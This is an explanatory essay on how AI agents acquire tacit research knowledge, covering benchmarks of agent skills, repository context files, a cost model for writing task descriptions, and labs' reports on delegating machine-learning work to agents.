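| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Longer instructions did not reliably help. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with pseudocode alone under most of the five search methods, and adding the prose description made its results worse under all of them. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code, but it improved a lot with all three hints.

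Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the agents' lack of ability. Even with pseudocode describing the change, they wrote many programs that crashed. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that may have come out after the models' training data ended. When Zhao and colleagues added an article explaining the tool, with examples, the share of that speed-up that o3-mini recovered fell from 10% to 6%. In another test, where o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous program, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

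However, nobody gave the same hints to human programmers. The hints may have left out important details, as machine-learning papers often do, and a good engineer might have got stuck in the same places.

### Later agents on the speedrun

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer agents do far better on a related task without hints. The company Prime Intellect runs a version in which the agent tries to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the optimizer, the starting weights and some settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

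People then improved their record too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a larger comparison of 18 models, lists a best result of 2,726 steps by Claude Fable 5. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so the agent closed

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} \approx 82\%$$

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the study, describes the human figure as a claimed record and reports that the leading models mostly found known techniques. If an agent already knows a technique from its training and can find out by experiment that it applies, the researcher doesn't need to explain it.

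In another test, *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology found a much lower figure: agents recovered 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing time tuning settings. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, names Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader on the test, which covers five months of human work under a fixed computing budget. The models were older, and tuning probably achieves more on Prime Intellect's task, which allows little else.

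*Aster* (2026) reports that three AI systems had each shortened the record on the full competition, by 0.9% to 1.6%. METR (2026) warns that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes. Agents now start from a higher level, but none of these studies varied the hints, so we don't know how much a detailed description would add.

### Guides written by people and by agents

Many agents can now open a "skill", a folder with instructions for a kind of task and sometimes scripts or examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written or selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

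One task was to identify flood-risk stations from measurements of river flow. Without a guide, the agents tried improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The guide named the standard method, which fits a Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls to use. With it, the agents succeeded 68.5% of the time. None of this knowledge was tacit, since the method is a published standard, but the agents didn't choose it until they were given the guide.

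The benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit to an ordinary user. Its organizers rejected tasks where the guide made no measurable difference, and chose guides from the top quarter by their own quality score. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the tasks under harder conditions. Performance fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which guides to load, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant guides from a collection of 34,000.

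Li, Liu and colleagues also had agents write their own guides. One session wrote a guide without solving the task, and a fresh session then tried the task using that guide.

| Agent | No guide | Its own guide | Human-curated guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

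An agent that writes a guide from what it already knows adds no new information, so a large gain would have been surprising. The losses had several causes. In the Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the guide in 10 of the 12 attempts that the researchers examined. In one Claude run, writing the guide used up the session before the agent delivered a solution. Another guide contained a confident statement that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent converted the units and got a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. This example is less clear-cut, because the benchmark's organizers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

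The size of the loss is uncertain. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, self-written guides lowered success by only 1.3 percentage points in an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that results from different versions are not directly comparable. Self-written guides showed no benefit in either version.

Shorter guides also seem to have helped more. Tasks with compact or standard-length guides gained about 20 points, while those with the most comprehensive guides gained 0.7. But only five tasks had guides that long, and nobody tried the same task with both a long guide and a shorter one, so we can't say that length caused the difference.

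Human-curated guides made success less likely on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would do, or a tool that the agent could not debug. Similarly, electrode equations led some laser builders to attempt needless precision. A guide's author can reduce the risk by stating when the procedure is unnecessary and what to do if it fails.

### Repository context files

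Software teams often keep a file called AGENTS.md in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history). The file tells agents how the project is organized, which tools to use and how to run the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from better-known repositories that had none.

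The developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated lowered it by 0.5 points on one set and 2 on the other, also within the range of chance. The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 138 tasks, the cost rose from \$1.15 to \$1.33 per task, a small increase compared with the cost of an hour of a researcher's time. This increase may depend on how the agent receives the file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study that found such files made Codex agents more efficient.

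The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, but they didn't find the relevant files any sooner. A likely reason is that the files repeated what the repository already contained. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

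Rewriting the descriptions of individual tasks helped much more. The researchers had a model add the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce each problem.

| Model | Original task description | Rewritten description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.3% | 46.9% |

The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution. It had instructions not to reveal the solution, and the researchers found no leaks when they inspected the descriptions for their own 138 tasks. But knowing the solution still helps a writer see which details matter. A researcher with an unsolved problem lacks that advantage, so her gain would probably be smaller than the 14 to 17 points in the study.

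The studies of skills and context files tested different kinds of text, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The skills contained specialist procedures for tasks that the organizers had chosen because such procedures helped. The context files mostly contained general information about a project that the agent could read for itself. Software was also among the fields that gained least from skills, at 11.6 points compared with 28.8 in natural science. A researcher with an hour to spend on instructions will probably get more from stating what counts as a correct result, or naming the method that experts use, than from describing the folder structure.

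### Maintainers, contractors and experienced developers

People also depend on knowledge that a written request leaves out. METR gave five real issues from one of its own repositories to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the repository's maintainers. The contractors were skilled programmers but took 5 to 18 times as long.

Five issues are too few for a precise estimate, and the contractors may have differed from the maintainers in skill as well as familiarity. The comparison also doesn't show that the maintainers' knowledge was tacit. The contractors eventually resolved the issues, so they could learn what they needed from the code or by experiment. METR did not test whether a ten-page introduction would have saved the contractors most of the time they spent.

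A claim that an agent matches a human expert depends on which people it is compared with. METR bases its estimates of how long a task agents can complete on the times of skilled people who are new to the task. In a talk summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR distinguished this baseline from one set by people who know the work well. An agent could match the contractors and still be much slower than the maintainers.

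*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on a METR trial of 16 developers working on real tasks in repositories they knew well. The developers had expected AI tools to shorten their work by 24%. According to METR's summary, which 3Blue1Brown reproduces, they took 19% longer with the tools.

One proposed explanation is that the tools lacked the developers' unstated knowledge of the repositories. A developer who knows that a strange-looking function exists to support an old customer has to explain this to the tool or correct its output afterwards, and may finish sooner without the tool. But the trial did not vary how much the developers wrote, so its results can't distinguish the effect of this missing knowledge from the effects of the tools' general unreliability or the time people spent waiting for them. The developers also worked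 alongside early-2025 tools rather than handing a whole task to a current agent.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR later gave agents tasks from repositories in the trial, with the software already installed so that they would not fail for lack of setup knowledge. METR was still concerned that the issue texts might not contain enough context. A February 2026 follow-up to the trial did not settle how much AI now speeds developers up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that METR warned of selection effects and called its findings for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". For example, a study that sometimes forbids AI will underestimate the gain if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

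### When a longer description is worth writing

A longer description can raise an agent's success rate and still waste the researcher's time. Suppose a task would take her 6 hours to do herself. She spends $w$ hours writing the description and $r$ hours reviewing each result, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If she keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds, she reviews $1/p$ results on average, so delegation costs her

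$$w + \frac{r}{p}$$

hours. She may also accept a result with a fault she hasn't noticed. If this happens with probability $q$ and costs $F$ hours to put right later, the expected cost is

$$w + \frac{r}{p} + qF$$

The following numbers are invented, with $F = 40$ hours.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, $w$ | 0.25 hours | 2 hours |
| Review of each result, $r$ | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
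| Chance of success, $p$ | 20% | 50% |
| Cost without unnoticed faults | 2.75 hours | 3 hours |
| Cost if $q$ is 10% for both | 6.75 hours | 7 hours |
| Cost if the long description cuts $q$ to 2% | 6.75 hours | 3.8 hours |

If we ignore unnoticed faults, the short description is slightly better, even though the agent fails four times out of five. With a 10% chance of an unnoticed fault, using either description is worse than doing the work oneself. The long description is worthwhile only if it makes such faults less likely. A sentence such as "check that the documents use the same template as the questions" could therefore help more by preventing an unnoticed fault than by raising the success rate.

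The last comparison depends on how often the researcher makes mistakes herself. If she would make the same kind of fault 2% of the time, doing the work herself takes 6.8 hours once those faults are counted, and delegating with the short description takes about as long.

The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures. If the agent fails because the description lacks a necessary fact, it will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a description either always works or never does, and the researcher does the task herself after one failure. If we ignore unnoticed faults, the short description then takes $0.25 + 0.5 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.55$ hours and the long one $2 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5.5$, so nearly all the time saved by the long description disappears. After a failure, she should usually look for what was missing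 before she asks for another attempt.

The real values of $p$ and $q$ are hard to know because automatic tests miss many problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to daily.dev's summary, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had accepted, so their judgments are not perfectly consistent. But if a researcher takes $p = 0.5$ from test results and half of those successes are unusable, the true figure is 0.25. Using the long description then takes her 4 hours if she catches every bad result, and longer if she doesn't.

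Review may also be taking more time. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs per developer rose several times faster than individual output.

Whether a long description is worthwhile also depends on how well the researcher knows the work. Delegating with one takes 3.8 hours, which saves time for someone who would need 6 hours to do the task, but not for a maintainer who could finish in 2. The people best able to write the description may therefore have the least reason to do so, unless others will reuse it. If five similar tasks share the description, writing it takes 0.4 hours per task and the total falls to 2.2 hours, only slightly more than the maintainer would need to do the task.

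In 1994, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel called information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer to a particular place in a form that a particular recipient can use. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to use it. The definition suits delegation to agents because the researcher only needs to compare the effort of transferring the knowledge with the effort of keeping the work, and doesn't need to decide whether the knowledge could ever be written down.

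Von Hippel argued that people tend to solve a problem where the sticky information is. When two parties each hold some of it, the work may move back and forth between them, or they may divide the problem so that less information has to move. A researcher who knows from the project's history why two runs differ in forty settings could pick the three worth testing and let the agent run the experiments. The agent would then need only those three settings, the code and a rule for comparing losses.

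## How agents can acquire knowledge that nobody wrote down

A researcher who picks three settings for an agent to test is using knowledge that would take her a long time to write down. But people can also pass on knowledge in other ways. The Glasgow physicists learned much of what they needed by adjusting the apparatus and having Checkhov in the room. An agent can also learn from experiments, old files and corrections.

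### Polanyi's paradox and the reply from machine learning

In 2014, the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and not others. People recognize faces and think up hypotheses without being able to state the rules they follow, but a programmer has to write out each step of a conventional program. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Computers mostly replaced people in routine tasks that people could break down into clear instructions, and did less well where the work needed judgment, common sense or flexibility.

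Machine learning avoids the need for written rules by using examples. To build a face-recognition program, developers collect labelled photographs and adjust a model's parameters until its answers match the labels. They don't have to specify what makes a face recognizable. A machine may therefore be able to acquire knowledge that people can't write down.

Learning this way requires enough examples with known outcomes. Developers can collect millions of labelled photographs, but a team that trains one very large model a year sees only one outcome a year.

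The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects to learning everything from data. Nobody has rules for recognizing faces, but for many other tasks people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. He compares ignoring that knowledge to joining a company, refusing to hear about its standard procedures, and trying to work them out by watching. The new employee might discover how the company really operates, but would be very inefficient.

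The same applies to delegated research. Suppose a researcher knows that the final losses of identical runs on her system have a standard deviation of 0.01. She can type that in a few seconds. An agent that has to estimate it from $n$ runs will have a relative error of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

so it needs about nine training runs to get within 25%. It makes sense to tell the agent whatever is easy to tell and use the slower routes for the rest.

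| Route | What the agent receives | Closest equivalent among the physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | A score after each attempt | A laser builder adjusting the circuit until a beam appears |
| Past runs and logs | Files left over from earlier work | Checkhov looking up a crystal in the Moscow notebooks |
| Records of people's work | Examples of what researchers did | Watching an expert for a week |
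| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks | The Glasgow notebook with its entries on grease |
| Correction | Comments on its work from a person | Checkhov helping in the Glasgow laboratory |

Watching an expert and working beside one are both forms of personal contact. An agent that trains on recordings gets only part of what watching an expert provides, because it can't ask the expert a question.

### Trial and error with a score

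Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks each time. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

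An experienced engineer has a feel for which changes will speed up a program. An agent without that feel can find such changes by timing many versions. But Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up it reports depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the figure does not apply to real training. The company doesn't say how much faster a person could make the code in a week.

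In April 2026, Anthropic published a more open-ended experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reached after training on correct answers.

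Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about \$18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents learned more per hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

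Nobody knew a solution beforehand, so the agents' instructions could not have included one. Trial and error can therefore produce new knowledge as well as recover what an expert already knows.

It worked in both cases because the agents had a score and could make many attempts. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes five minutes on one processor, the agent needs about 8 processor-hours on average to succeed. SmolLM3's full run took roughly 250,000 processor-hours, so a hundred runs like it would take 25 million.

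Teams therefore experiment on small models, but some problems don't appear in them, such as the loss spikes in Meta's largest model, which resembled PaLM's. Checkpoints make some trials on the large model practical, since an agent can restart training just before a spike and test a remedy within a few hundred steps. Restarting from a checkpoint is much less useful for testing fixes to a poor mixture of training data, whose effects may take weeks to appear.

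Faults are easier to investigate when they cause an obvious failure. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic presumably chose a favourable example, but the method suits crashes because each test has a clear result, whereas SmolLM3's seed bug let the run continue and the scores improve.

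### Past runs and logs

An agent that can read the results of the last experiment doesn't have to repeat it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product using only code written by Codex, the company's coding agent. The engineers gave Codex access to the application's logs and performance measurements, and each agent worked on its own isolated copy of the application. The engineers could then ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the start-up time, look for the cause of the delay and check its own fix.

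An agent with access to logs can look up facts as questions arise, so the researcher does not have to know in advance which facts it will need. The agent still has to think of the question, and the logs have to contain the answer.

Logs also record what happened more often than why it happened. A settings file may show that somebody halved the learning rate, while the reason appears only in a chat message. Lopopolo says that anything Codex can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including chat threads and what people have in their heads.

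Anthropic has tested how well models use the record of an unfinished investigation. It took 129 moments when its researchers went in an unhelpful direction during sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The sessions dealt with questions such as why a training run kept crashing. Models saw only the work before each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice.

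At moments when the researcher's choice was known to be poor, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had the better proposal 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. Using only these moments favours the models. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

Suppose every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and a fraction $w$ belongs to the first. The model has the better proposal more than half the time only if

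$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w) > 0.5$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 68%. Unless researchers take a wrong turn at more than two-thirds of their decisions, they would do better to keep choosing the next step themselves and use the model for a second opinion. The calculation is rough, since Anthropic gives the 20% as an approximate figure for its models in general. Still, the improvement over five months suggests that models are getting better at recognizing a wrong turn from the written record.

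### Recording people at work

Logs miss most of what an expert does with her hands and much of what she decides without comment. Carl Zimmer's article in The New York Times (2026) describes an attempt to record both in biology. At the start-up Transfyr, most of the scientists wear small cameras on headbands, three other cameras film each workstation, and the scientists narrate their work into microphones. AI models identify the objects and actions in the recordings and describe every few seconds of video. The company also records the lot numbers of glove boxes, in case fumes from the gloves affect an experiment.

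One recording captured a clear case of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge. Charlie Low, a technician known for getting experiments to work, was extracting RNA from cells. She started her timer late, so a reaction ran for 120 seconds instead of the 90 in the protocol. The extra time turned out to improve the experiment. She couldn't have put it in a written protocol because she hadn't noticed it, and a visitor might have missed it too.

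Finding such details is harder than recording them. If the system compares 1,000 irrelevant details with the outcomes of experiments, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will appear to matter. Somebody then has to test those by varying them deliberately. Brian Nosek, who studies replication, told The New York Times that Transfyr would have to show that its system improves science. He suggested recording half the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with the other half.

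Collins was optimistic about the project because molecular biology is a mature field. He doubted it would reveal much in fields where scientists disagree even about which experiments are informative. By his reasoning, recordings should be more useful for learning to launch and monitor a standard training run than for learning which new architecture to investigate.

Recording machine-learning researchers at work mostly wouldn't require cameras, because their commands, code changes and messages already pass through computers. A model could train on these records to predict what a researcher would do next, and it might pick up habits that she couldn't describe, including bad ones. But if she glances at a loss curve and stops the run, the record contains her command but not what she noticed. Transfyr's narration might help, although people can only narrate what they are aware of.

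The models that learned to predict which research ideas would work had trained on published results, which leave out most of the work behind them. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that also draws on finished work. It uses notes on the style and structure of 127 publications, including 32 of Zhang's own, to help social scientists write papers. An agent can learn from these notes how Zhang introduces a contribution, but not which projects he abandoned or why.

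### Memory between tasks

A person who has worked on a project for a month remembers what went wrong in the first week. An agent starting a new session usually has to learn this from stored notes. Lopopolo's team keeps such notes in the repository with the code. The notes include plans for complex work, with logs of progress and decisions, so that an agent can find out why an earlier one chose a particular design.

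The team first put everything in one large instruction file. It took up space the agent needed for the task, made every rule look equally important, and quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections.

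The team also turned some lessons into programs. When a reviewer objects to something in the code, the team may add the objection to the documentation or write an automatic check for it. The check's error message includes instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets the advice when it breaks the rule. Nobody has to predict which tasks will need it.

In the same way, a training team could automate the check on data files that Apertus lacked. Deciding whether a slow improvement in test scores was worth investigating would be harder to automate.

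The agents also picked up unwritten conventions from the code without anybody intending it, but they had no reliable way of telling which ones the team would want to keep. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They later wrote down some general principles and set agents to look for departures from them.

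The project produced about a million lines of code in five months, which the team estimates is a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. The team started with an empty repository, so it could organize everything for agents from the beginning. A machine-learning group with ten years of old scripts would have much more to write down. Lopopolo cautions that the agents' ability to complete whole features depends on this repository and may not carry over to others without similar investment.

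The content of an agent's memory also matters. The notes in the PRAXIS experiments helped, but the self-written guides in SkillsBench did not, probably because the PRAXIS agent had practised first and so had something new to record.

### Working beside a person

Correction is particularly useful for mismatched salience, because the researcher only has to recognize the agent's mistake. For example, someone at Marin could stop an agent that was about to delete the intentional copies of FLAN.

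This is the closest an agent comes to Checkhov's visit, but it takes up a person's time. It also works only if the agent's mistakes are visible, and a summary of an overnight run may not show them.

Agents may already have acquired some of the know-how that researchers used to get by asking colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions went instead. OpenAI staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

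OpenAI's infrastructure is internal, so the agents can't have relied only on general knowledge from public text. They probably learned the rest from the code, the documentation and the errors they met. Much of what people asked about at office hours was therefore available without asking a colleague, even if asking had been the quickest way to get it. Improvements to the infrastructure may also have reduced the number of questions, and OpenAI did not separate their effect from that of the agents.

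If researchers stop asking each other for help, they may also stop sharing other knowledge that comes up in those conversations. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described the small favours that Claude had replaced as lost opportunities for people to work together. A newcomer who asks why a script fails may also hear that the team no longer trusts the dataset it uses. An agent that fixes the script has no reason to mention this unless somebody has recorded it. Zhang similarly warns of a crisis in graduate training.

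### Do agents learn on the job?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models do not build up context on the job as people do. A new colleague becomes more useful over several months because each correction affects how they approach the next task. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it may repeat a mistake that a researcher has already corrected in ten earlier sessions.

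A team can get a lot of work out of agents by giving them stored notes, as Lopopolo's project shows. But notes contain only what a person or an agent has managed to write down. The next agent can learn from them to check the data order when a curve looks noisy, but they won't give it a trainer's sense of how noisy is too noisy. Training the model on past sessions might convey that sense, if the team had enough sessions. Trial and error may also make that sense unnecessary, just as it made the engineer's feel for fast code unnecessary.

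Agents have improved considerably since Patel made his argument. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026.

This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic also released several new models during that time, and a more capable model may need fewer corrections without having learned anything about the company. To test whether the agent had learned, a team could use the same model for three months and compare its first and last weeks on similar tasks. It could then repeat some of the last week's tasks without the stored notes to see how much the notes had helped.

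A better model helps every team that can buy access to it, even one that keeps no records, but accumulated context helps only the team that collected it. If the team stores that context in files, a new model can use it immediately.

Zhang is more pessimistic about agents and tacit knowledge. He classifies research tasks by how easily people can turn them into explicit procedures and by how much tacit knowledge they require. He argues that every stage of research includes some work to delegate and some to keep. For instance, an agent might run a statistical analysis well, but a person has to judge whether the result makes sense in the field. He thinks agents work fast, cover a lot of material and apply methods well, but are weak at original theory and tacit knowledge of a field.

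The framework is a useful reminder not to hand over a whole stage just because most of it is routine. But Zhang's argument is conceptual and untested, and it concerns social science. Zhang also treats tacit knowledge as a reason for researchers to keep a task themselves. That follows for an agent that works only from instructions, but much less clearly for one that can run a hundred experiments.

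### What the laboratories say they delegate

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

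Agents also needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks probably had clearer results than research in general, which would also make them better suited to trial and error.

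High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0 to 5 and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

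A request to "find out why this run is worse" could count towards the 26% if Claude did most of the investigation and the researcher supervised. The figure is therefore some evidence that short task descriptions are often enough when an agent has the right files and tools. But a supervising researcher can supply whatever the description lacked, and the percentage doesn't show how often that happened.

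Anthropic based its measurement on internal records such as Slack messages and documents, which may undercount the human contribution that matters most here. A researcher who glances at a result and decides not to pursue it, or who mentions a problem to a colleague over lunch, may leave no record.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post reproduced there, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish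 said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR estimated the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's researchers mainly used the models as assistants. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual.

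These measurements don't show why people were still needed. A researcher may intervene to supply a forgotten fact, approve the use of more processors, change the goal, or correct a mistake the agent made despite having all the information it needed. She may also reject a result for a reason she can't put into words. Only this last case clearly suggests tacit knowledge, but OpenAI's figure includes all of them. If researchers recorded the reason for each intervention, a laboratory could see how many a longer description would have prevented. It could then ask another researcher to try to explain the cases that the first one could not.
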